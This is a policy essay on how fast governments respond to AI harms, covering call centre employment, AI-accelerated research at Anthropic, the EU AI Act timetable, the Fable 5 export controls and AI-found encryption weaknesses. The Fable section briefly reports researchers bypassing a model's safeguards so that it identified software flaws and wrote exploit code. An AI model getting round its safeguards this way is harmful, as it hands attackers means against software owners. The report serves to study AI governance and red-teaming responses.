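Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and followed more than ten years of growth. It is a small drop for a job that seemed as likely as any to vanish quickly, since chatbots have answered customers' questions in some form for years.

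A loss of 5.3 percent in a little under three years is about 1.9 percent a year. If that rate continued, half the jobs would be gone after about 36 years. The average covers a lot of variation, as it did with Chinese imports, and the rate could increase. But so far the decline is closer in pace to globalisation than to anything that happened in 2020.

The pattern for individual workers is also familiar. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centres moved to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

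In the Philippines, one of the world's main providers of call centre work, contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, 2026). This growth is compatible with the trend. The figure covers one year in one country and includes back-office work such as accounting, and employers in rich countries may have moved work to Manila while cutting their total staff. Still, if AI could already replace most call centre workers cheaply, it should have hurt the Philippines early, and the 2025 figure shows little sign of that.

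AI's part in the global decline is also uncertain. The fall coincided with the spread of chatbots, but companies might have needed fewer agents anyway as customers moved to apps and websites. A fall in the total number of jobs cannot separate these causes, but wage data and records of which callers' questions software now handles would help.

### How long recognition takes

Anthropic had better information about its own progress than any government did, but still took months to acknowledge how fast it was moving. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate reached before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

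Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was speeding up the company's research by less than a factor of two, but a private version said it was "plausible" that the speed-up had passed that mark. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

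On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. If METR is right about July, the first signs had appeared nearly four months earlier.

Outside experts were surprised too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, while Anthropic's unreleased models made the acceleration visible.

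The financial comparison describes this part of the problem best. The important facts were inside a private company, the public account was more reassuring than the private one, and outsiders learned more only because the company let inspectors in. Nobody has shown that the acceleration caused any harm in those four months, but an official who relied on published reports would have started late.

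Slow harm can take even longer to recognise, although nobody is hiding it. Revelio published its finding 34 months after call centre employment peaked. Monthly figures fluctuate, so a statistician needs a couple of years to distinguish a lasting decline of 2 percent a year from a temporary dip. By contrast, the Japanese regulator could see an eightfold increase within weeks.

### The timetable of the EU's AI Act

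The European Union recognised early that AI needed rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Date | Step | Time from the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | – |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agree on its terms | 32 months |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 months |
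| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply, including one on social scoring | 45 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 months |
| 27 July 2026 | An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postpones the duties for high-risk systems | 63 months |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 79 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | 87 months |

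The duties for high-risk systems were the core of the original proposal. Under the 2024 law, they would have applied in August 2026 for most listed uses and in August 2027 for products. The Digital Omnibus, which has entered into force (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), delayed those dates by 16 and 12 months, partly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready.

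ChatGPT appeared during this process. The Commission's draft sorted AI by intended use, which made little sense for a model that could write both poems and malware, so legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. That chapter now applies more than two years before the rules the Commission started with.

The EU can also move faster than the table suggests. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law eight months later. It included a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) puts the start of the ban in December 2026. Such a narrow ban needs no technical standards, and few people defend the apps it prohibits. Detailed duties for thousands of companies took most of the time, because they need both a legal text and people who can say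 what compliance means.

A timetable of six or seven years would be adequate for call centres, where the workforce is shrinking by 2 percent a year, but far too slow for cyberattacks that happen within one autumn.

### A worked example

Suppose that a government recognises a problem today and needs 22 months to respond, the time between the failure of Lehman Brothers and the Dodd-Frank Act. If the harm doubles every *d* months, it will meanwhile grow by a factor of

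2^(22/*d*).

The table applies this to three invented harms. It is an illustration and not a forecast.

| The harm doubles every | Growth in 22 months | Growth in 11 months | Time until the harm is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About 160-fold | About 13-fold | 10 months |
| 6 months | About 13-fold | 3.6-fold | 20 months |
| 5 years | 29 percent | 14 percent | Almost 17 years |

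If a government took twice as long as necessary to respond to the slowest harm, the problem would get a little worse, so it would do better to take the extra time and get the law right. With the fastest harm, the same delay would make the problem more than ten times as large, so a crude measure now could easily do more good than a better one later.

Slowing the harm helps as much as speeding up the response by the same factor. A harm that doubles every six months grows as much in 22 months as one that doubles every three months does in 11. Pachocki published OpenAI's data to support a proposal of this kind. AI companies would agree on common limits, partly in terms of loss, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing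 his company's loss curve and welcoming shared measures. He cautioned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit because it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve problems. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its models became much more capable.

Real harms rarely keep doubling at a steady rate for two years. If Japan's breach reports kept doubling every two months, they would grow about 2,000-fold in 22 months, but companies would fix their systems or disconnect them long before that. The formula also doesn't work for a harm that comes all at once. If one attack could shut down a country's hospitals, there would be no early cases from which to measure growth, and the outcome would depend on the defences already in place. This is the strongest part of the nuclear comparison, and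 the autumn's breach figures and the call centre data are not evidence for or against it.

### Evidence that would favour each comparison

Each comparison makes predictions that somebody could check over the next few years.

| Comparison | The rate it describes best | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Growth in capability and misuse | Attacks keep doubling within months in many countries, and investigators confirm AI's role in most of a random sample |
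| Financial crisis | Recognition of hidden risks | Companies' records show that they knew of serious dangers long before officials did, or one shared flaw disables many companies within days |
| Globalisation | Harm to workers | Employment in exposed jobs falls by a few percent a year for a decade, and the people who leave don't recover their earnings |
| Nuclear technology | The worst single event | Tests show that a model gives small groups the means to kill on a large scale, with no defence available in time |
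| Electricity | Changes in how organisations work | Productivity rises mainly in companies that redesign their work, several years after they buy AI |

Some results would weaken these comparisons. If call centre employment began to fall by 10 percent a year, and the Philippines lost jobs along with other countries, globalisation would be too slow a model even for AI's effect on jobs. If cyberattacks declined again once companies had repaired their software, that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which defenders eventually catch up, over the pandemic comparison.

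Regulators receive new breach reports every day, so the breach figures could settle part of this question first, but only if regulators start asking victims what tools the attackers used. The productivity evidence will take much longer.

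## How much can governments do, and how quickly?

A new law usually takes years, but governments can do a good deal without one. In June 2026 the American government forced a leading AI model offline about a day after a company reported a problem with it. Officials relied on an export law passed in 2018, before such models existed. They also acted on bank security in April and on encryption in December without new legislation. Whether they could do as well in a worse emergency depends on their money, legal authority, staff, information and coordination.

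### What governments have

The US government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a small budget for the work people expect of it. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, out of $1.85 billion for its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). IFP, an American think tank, also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the center's 2026 funding to about $15 million. It estimates that even a limited version of the center would need $26 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who wants to put the center into law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

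The center's budget limits how many people it can hire. At Thomas's figure of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, the whole budget would pay for 15 engineers and leave nothing for computers.

| | US center | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $15 million in 2026 | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Part of the European Commission's budget, with about €9 million offered in 2025 for outside technical help |
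| Staff | Few, with no permanent director in November 2026 | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | More than 125 in 2025 |
| Power over developers | None of its own; tests models by agreement | None of its own; tests models by agreement | Can demand documents, test models, order a withdrawal and propose fines |

The American center has also had trouble keeping a leader. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By November the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

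The government is also short of people to defend computer networks. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had nearly 1,000 fewer staff in 2026 than in January 2025, and the administration proposed cutting its budget by a further $707 million, MeriTalk reported. The executive order of 2 June directed officials to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days, but the text in the Federal Register makes this "subject to the availability of appropriations".

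The EU is well ahead on legal authority. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, which could reach $1.5 billion for a developer with sales of $50 billion. The procedure gives the company chances to respond, which is fair but makes it poorly suited to an emergency that lasts one evening. The American center has no such powers. In June a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill, which would give the center a basis in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

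Governments get most of their information about frontier models from the companies. Anthropic let the American government and Britain's institute test the safeguards of its Fable 5 model before release, and it has since promised government testers earlier access, technical staff to work beside them and a share of its computing power. These offers would help an office with a budget of $15 million a year, but they would also leave the testers dependent on the company whose model they are judging.

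Coordination is difficult because responsibility for AI in the US government is spread across many departments. The June order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, while the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough for early testing. The testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the Commerce Department, but officials asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Reporting directly to the White House could speed up a decision in an emergency, but it also makes a test result less believable if the people receiving it want a particular model released or a particular company punished.

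### The banks and Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the largest American banks to discuss what the model meant for them. Bessent and Powell needed no new powers to do this, because banks seldom refuse to meet with the officials who supervise them.

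Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called the meeting extremely beneficial in a speech on 27 April. But in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) also acknowledged that banks of all sizes were worried about getting access to Mythos. A bank with access might find its own flaws before an attacker did. The Federal Reserve supervises banks and not AI developers, so it could warn a small bank about Mythos but couldn't order Anthropic to give the bank access.

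On 17 April the Federal Reserve and two other regulators also clarified that their guidance to banks on risky models did not cover generative AI or AI agents. Bowman said supervisors had been stretching the old guidance beyond its purpose, and that banks could rely on their other risk controls in the meantime. Bowman may well be right about the guidance, but the clarification left banks without specific instructions for the newest kind of AI in the month regulators became most concerned about it.

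The regulators' inspectors then closed part of the gap. Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that, by July, AI was a topic in every routine examination by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Examiners asked who could step in if a system failed, whether the bank could switch it off, and how it would drop a supplier whose system attackers had compromised. They were gathering facts and did not yet require particular answers. An agency whose inspectors already visit every bank can add such questions within weeks, but nobody inspects AI developers in this way.

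### The Fable 5 export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards against misuse. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, called administration officials on Thursday evening after its researchers found a way past some of the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take it down at 1 p.m. on Friday, citing a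 national security threat without giving details.

Anthropic did not do so, and the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone, including users in the United States. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

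The department sent the letter under a procedure for privately notifying a particular company, in writing, that it now needs an export licence. This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The department cited a rule about foreign military intelligence and a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

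Both parts of that argument were open to challenge. The military-intelligence rule concerns certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The argument also depended on treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which the department would have had little need for if it already had that power.

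The government's best answer is that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this answer weak. The export rules exempt the finished form of a program even though an engineer can sometimes recover the original code from it, so the possibility of copying has not been enough to count as an export before. The essay calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

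The episode also seems at odds with the voluntary approach of the executive order that the president had signed ten days earlier. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that he signed it after postponing a nearly identical draft in May. The two did not legally conflict, because the order left agencies' powers under other laws untouched. But a developer that read the order in early June would not have expected a licence requirement the following week.

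The government stopped Fable in about a day and took 18 days to lift the controls. On 26 June the department let a group of American organisations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it removed the controls on both models, after Anthropic trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. According to Anthropic, the government's testing center tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

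It is doubtful that the danger justified the shutdown. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with access to the older models can repeat the test. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed the report, said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research.

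A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Officials who cannot yet judge a threat have some reason to stop the model first and investigate later. But if Anthropic's result is right, a few government engineers could have run the same requests on older models that Friday, before anyone sent the letter. The center did test the safeguards, but the company didn't report the results until the controls were being lifted.

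The two sides also had no agreed measure of how serious such a bypass is. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting one. The draft measure is based on how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first of these.

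Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, said the affair illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. But it also had an effect beyond Anthropic, because a company is more likely to agree to a voluntary request when it has just seen what may follow a refusal. On the day of the partial approval, another AI developer said that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners, and that it had told officials who they were.

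### The weaknesses in encryption

While testing unreleased models in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered mathematical weaknesses in part of the encryption that internet users rely on. The companies told the American government before the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, and are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries.

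On 2 December, three days before the companies spoke publicly, three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets, and that the administration and the companies coordinated statements to calm them. Officials had had time to prepare their statements, so this was a failure of coordination more than of speed.

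The technical remedy was ready because NIST had been working on a different threat. It began looking for new encryption methods in 2016, since a large quantum computer could one day break the old ones, and it published the first finished standards in August 2024. These "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics and do not share the newly found weaknesses. If NIST had waited for an emergency, officials in December 2026 would have had a warning but no replacement to recommend.

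Adopting the standards is slower. The NSA sets security requirements for the government's most sensitive networks, but it can only advise most companies to switch. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to switch in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. If two leading technology companies need up to seven months, a hospital with old equipment and a small IT department will need much longer. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) reads the joint statement as a sign that no collapse is imminent, so there may be time to switch.

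Secrecy also makes repairs harder to plan. Security researchers often report a flaw privately so that the owner of the affected system can repair it before attackers learn of it. Here, everyone who uses the affected cryptography would need to know, and telling them which algorithm is weak would also tell attackers. The advice to switch is the same whichever algorithm is weak, but a bank that doesn't know which one it is can't tell which systems to replace first.

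### Old powers and borrowed knowledge

| | Mythos | Fable 5 | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew first | Anthropic | Amazon's researchers | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Power used | Supervision of banks | Export licensing | Security advice, with requirements for sensitive government networks |
| Time taken | A meeting in April, questions in every bank examination by July | About a day to stop the model, 18 days to lift the controls | Three days between the government's warning and the companies' account; the time since discovery is secret |
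| What officials improvised | A response to banks that wanted access | The legal theory, the deadline and the terms for lifting the controls | The public explanation |

In all three cases a company knew of the danger before the government did, and officials responded with authority they already had. Central bankers also relied on existing authority in 2008, but they knew the firms they were dealing with. In 2026 the government had the power to stop Fable but didn't know enough to tell whether it should.

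A government that relies on companies for warnings also learns of a danger only when a company chooses to report it. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and sells its own AI services, so outsiders can only guess at its mix of motives. A developer could report a rival's minor flaw and keep quiet about a serious one in its own model, and officials without their own testers would struggle to notice the omission.

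These three episodes are a small sample, all American and all about computer security, where a few experts can demonstrate a danger in an afternoon. We can learn little from them about how quickly a government would respond to falling wages, which no company is likely to call the government to report.

### Are states weak or unprepared?

One view is that governments are too weak to govern AI. Developers can pay engineers more and know more about the models, and a court might find that an emergency order went too far. Even a lawful order would address only part of the danger. In Anthropic's tests, the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5 included Kimi K2.7, which comes from a Chinese company and could not be covered by an American order to Anthropic.

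The opposing view is that governments have formidable powers but have failed to prepare or chosen not to act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, for example, has had the power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices since 1938. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, in an inquiry that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

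The FTC has no AI law behind it, but it can compel a developer to hand over information that the government's own testing center can only request. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC's lawyers can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew, but this takes months and concerns the past, and they can't establish from documents what next month's model will be able to do. A dangerous model also might not break any consumer protection law if its developer had described it honestly.

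The funding figures support the view that governments lack the will to act. The center has $15 million, and Obernolte suggests $100 million. The difference is less than 5 percent of NIST's appropriation, so a large economy could easily cover it. In January Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. But the administration's next budget proposal included cuts to NIST.

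Money would not solve the problem at once, because few people can do the testing and new testers need time to learn it. Britain's experience gives some support to preparing early. Its institute had several times the American center's funding in 2025, and Anthropic invited it to test Fable before the launch, although it couldn't force the company to do so. In July the British government's science office published five AI scenarios so that departments could test their policies against them, as Aldane reports in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. In December the Institute for Government, a London think tank, addressed the advice in *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* to Andy Burnham's government. The think tank treats readiness as something ministers can still achieve.

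The record of 2026 fits the second view when a government needs to stop a specific company that it has power over. The first view is closer to the truth when officials must judge an unfamiliar model or get thousands of organisations to replace their encryption. More determined ministers could hire testers and pay for repairs, but neither would be ready within a week.

### Countries without frontier developers

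Most governments could not have done what the Commerce Department did in June, because they have no frontier developer to send a letter to. The controls still affected them, because they covered foreign nationals from allied countries as well as hostile ones. When the department relaxed the controls on 26 June, it did so first for American organisations. A hospital in Portugal that had used Fable to check its software would have lost access overnight, and the Portuguese government had no part in the decision.

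Such countries also learn of dangers later, or only if an ally tells them. The United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency on the cryptographic discoveries, and the agency could confirm that they were new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Governments that were not briefed had to work from a public statement that named no algorithm.

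A large market can partly make up for having no domestic AI developer. The EU has about 450 million people, so a company will usually accept its rules to keep selling there. If a country of five million made the same demands, the company might leave. A small country could gain some influence by adopting the same rules as its neighbours and sharing a testing office with them, since one test of a model can serve every country that uses the model.

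The five comparisons mostly assume states that are richer and better connected than most developing countries. The financial comparison assumes a central bank that can supply whatever money the system needs. In October 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to provide dollars to the central banks of Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore, but most developing countries had no such arrangement. Access to the best defensive models could follow the same pattern, with a few partners among the first to get it. Countries that couldn't make or pre-order vaccines were similarly left waiting in 2021.

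The comparison with globalisation assumes that one government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. Suppose an American bank pays a Manila call centre $6,000 a year for one worker, then replaces that worker with an AI service costing $2,000. The bank keeps $4,000 and an American AI company receives the rest, so the full $6,000 now stays in the United States, where the Philippine government can't tax it to pay for retraining.

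These countries still have options. They can run downloadable models on their own computers, and Kimi K2.7's results suggest that a less capable model is good enough for some defensive work. They can adopt NIST's free, public encryption standards. They can also require hospitals and banks to keep backups and have a second supplier in case a foreign government switches off the first. This last measure would have been useful on 12 June in any country, including the United States.

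## Do crises produce good rules?

Governments alarmed by AI in 2026 fell back on old national laws because no binding international agreement on frontier models existed. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding rules are close to impossible for now, that a crisis could briefly make them possible, and that the quality of the rules will depend on what governments have prepared by then. They don't welcome a crisis, and call their approach "explicitly second-best".

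### The deadlock

The United States can regulate its AI companies at home, so it gains little from a treaty that binds them. China won't let outside inspectors examine its models' weights and training. Countries such as Britain want American investment and access to the best models, and international bodies have little power to enforce anything. Companies also far outspend regulators. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, whereas the EU allocated about €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act.

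The deadlock has eased slightly since the paper appeared in March. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported in mid-September that each country saw the other as the problem. Yet Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) describes a proposal made that month for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. At a summit in Washington on 25 September, their presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

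The summit produced no binding agreement. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that President Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) also contrasts the talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. So the two rivals could agree to warn each other without a disaster first, but they have not agreed to limit what their companies build.

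### How a crisis could break it

A focusing event is a sudden, visible shock that draws attention to a problem and makes new policy politically possible. In political scientist Thomas Birkland's definition, the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. This shortens recognition time, since officials can't spend months deciding whether there is a problem when everyone has seen it on the news.

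Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that problems, proposed solutions, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood move through politics as three independent "streams". A law becomes likely when the three meet. A disaster can draw attention to a problem and change the public mood, but someone must already have a workable proposal.

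Wilkinson and colleagues name four factors that help a crisis lead to lasting rules. The first is framing, because people will accept less change if they see an isolated accident than if they see a threat to everyone. Second, someone must have the authority to act, and others must see it as legitimate. Third, existing channels, such as laws, emergency procedures and international forums, turn decisions into action. Finally, governments and companies need compatible incentives, or they will undo the reform once attention moves on. The table shows how the paper applies these factors to three crises.

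| | Financial crisis, 2008 | WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | A shared economic threat with a known cause | An indiscriminate attack that hit hospitals | Disputed origins, misinformation and distrust of experts |
| Authority | Central banks and finance ministries | Technical experts, especially Britain's new cybersecurity agency | A weakened World Health Organization |
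| Channels | Established regulators and the G20 | Informal contacts between companies and officials, but no international body in charge | No international body able to enforce a response |
| Incentives | All major economies suffered at once | Damage spread widely and at random | Governments competed for vaccines and blamed each other |
| Result | New national and international bank rules | Strong reform in Britain, little internationally | Few lasting international rules |

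### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It began to spread on 12 May 2017, copying itself between vulnerable Windows computers without anyone having to open an attachment. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries.

Britain's National Health Service was among the worst affected. Staff couldn't open patient records, hospitals cancelled operations and appointments, and ambulances had to take patients elsewhere. The attack disrupted about a third of NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. Some trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because they hadn't received central advice soon enough. The attack cost the NHS £92 million, and one estimate of the worldwide cost was $8 billion.

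Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw in March, two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The spread stopped that evening because Marcus Hutchins, an independent security researcher, registered a web address that nobody owned. WannaCry tried to contact this address before encrypting a computer, and shut down if it got an answer. Hutchins didn't know at the time that registering the address would stop the attack.

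Private security companies led the early response, together with the National Cyber Security Centre, which had opened only months before. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies and brought cyber risks into the work of its central emergency unit. Investigators traced the attack to a group linked to North Korea.

The international results were modest. Governments condemned the attack on hospitals, and Wilkinson and colleagues credit the episode with making clear that states should not attack critical infrastructure. But UN experts had already developed norms for cyberspace by 2015, and these remained voluntary. No international institution had jurisdiction over such an attack or a procedure in place for handling one.

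The paper concludes that the response to a narrow technical crisis is easier to coordinate than the response to a broad one. That seems likely, but WannaCry is weaker evidence for it than it appears, because the attack ended through luck. If the program had not contained the check that allowed it to be stopped, informal contacts among experts might look much less effective. The reforms also improved coordination more than they changed how organisations manage their software, since poor security practice was still letting in AI-assisted attacks in 2026.

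### Chernobyl and climate change

The Chernobyl disaster led to international rules much faster. A reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Fallout drifted across Europe while the Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident. The IAEA brought in experts from 62 countries, who drafted two conventions within five weeks. Member states adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One requires countries to give early notice of a nuclear accident and took effect in October. The other sets out how they should help each other and took effect the following February.

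The experts had earlier texts to work from. Watanabe writes in *Multilateral conventions* that the IAEA had circulated model agreements on emergency help in 1967 and published guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), the Soviet Union had helped draft the reporting guidelines, which became the basis of the notification convention. The disaster led governments to accept the earlier advice as binding.

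The duty had large gaps. A government had to report a release of radiation only if it was likely to cross a border and mattered for another country's safety. The head of the Soviet delegation said his government had been slow in April because it had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave the country. Under the new convention, the same misjudgement could have caused the same delay. The Netherlands wanted countries to report any accident that required an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference deferred that proposal. The convention also excluded nuclear weapons accidents, although the five nuclear powers promised to disclose those likely to affect a neighbour.

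Hans Blix, who led the IAEA, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today". Neither convention made reactors safer. Countries did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994, eight years after the explosion. Western European governments reported losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly from contaminated food, and the Soviet Union refused to consider compensation.

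An AI disaster could plausibly lead to a similar result, with countries quickly agreeing to report incidents and send help but postponing payment for damage and limits on development. The United States and China have already agreed on a channel for incidents, so the easiest step, agreeing to report them, may not require a disaster.

Climate change has had no comparable effect, despite decades of destructive storms, floods and fires. Wilkinson and colleagues point to disputes about cause, conflicting national interests and the difficulty of winning support for expensive measures. Everyone could trace Chernobyl's fallout to one reactor, but a flood has several causes, and the emissions behind it come from every country. Harm from AI could be easy or hard to trace. Investigators might trace a hospital attack to a particular model, but nobody could trace a gradual fall in clerical wages that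 way.

### What three cases can show

Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three cases because the responses differed. The cases are good illustrations, but they can't show what causes a crisis to produce good rules. If each of the four factors is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and the paper examines only three crises. The researchers also judged the factors after they knew how each crisis had ended, which made it easy to see clear framing in the successes and confusion in the failures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists what turns a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster or near miss, into effective change as an open research question.

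The 2008 crisis shows how much these judgements can vary. The Chatham House paper says that people understood well how financial trouble spread, which allowed a rapid diagnosis. In the Time article *We Must Prepare For an AI Bubble Now*, by contrast, Ganesh Sitaraman and Asad Ramzanali write that policymakers "struggled to understand the interconnectedness" of mortgage markets and the rest of the financial system, and had few ready ideas for repairing it.

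The 2008 financial crisis mostly supports Sitaraman and Ramzanali. Economists had understood bank runs since at least the 1930s, but lenders and officials didn't know which firms held the worst losses. If large reforms followed anyway, a clear understanding of the crisis may matter less than the Chatham House paper suggests.

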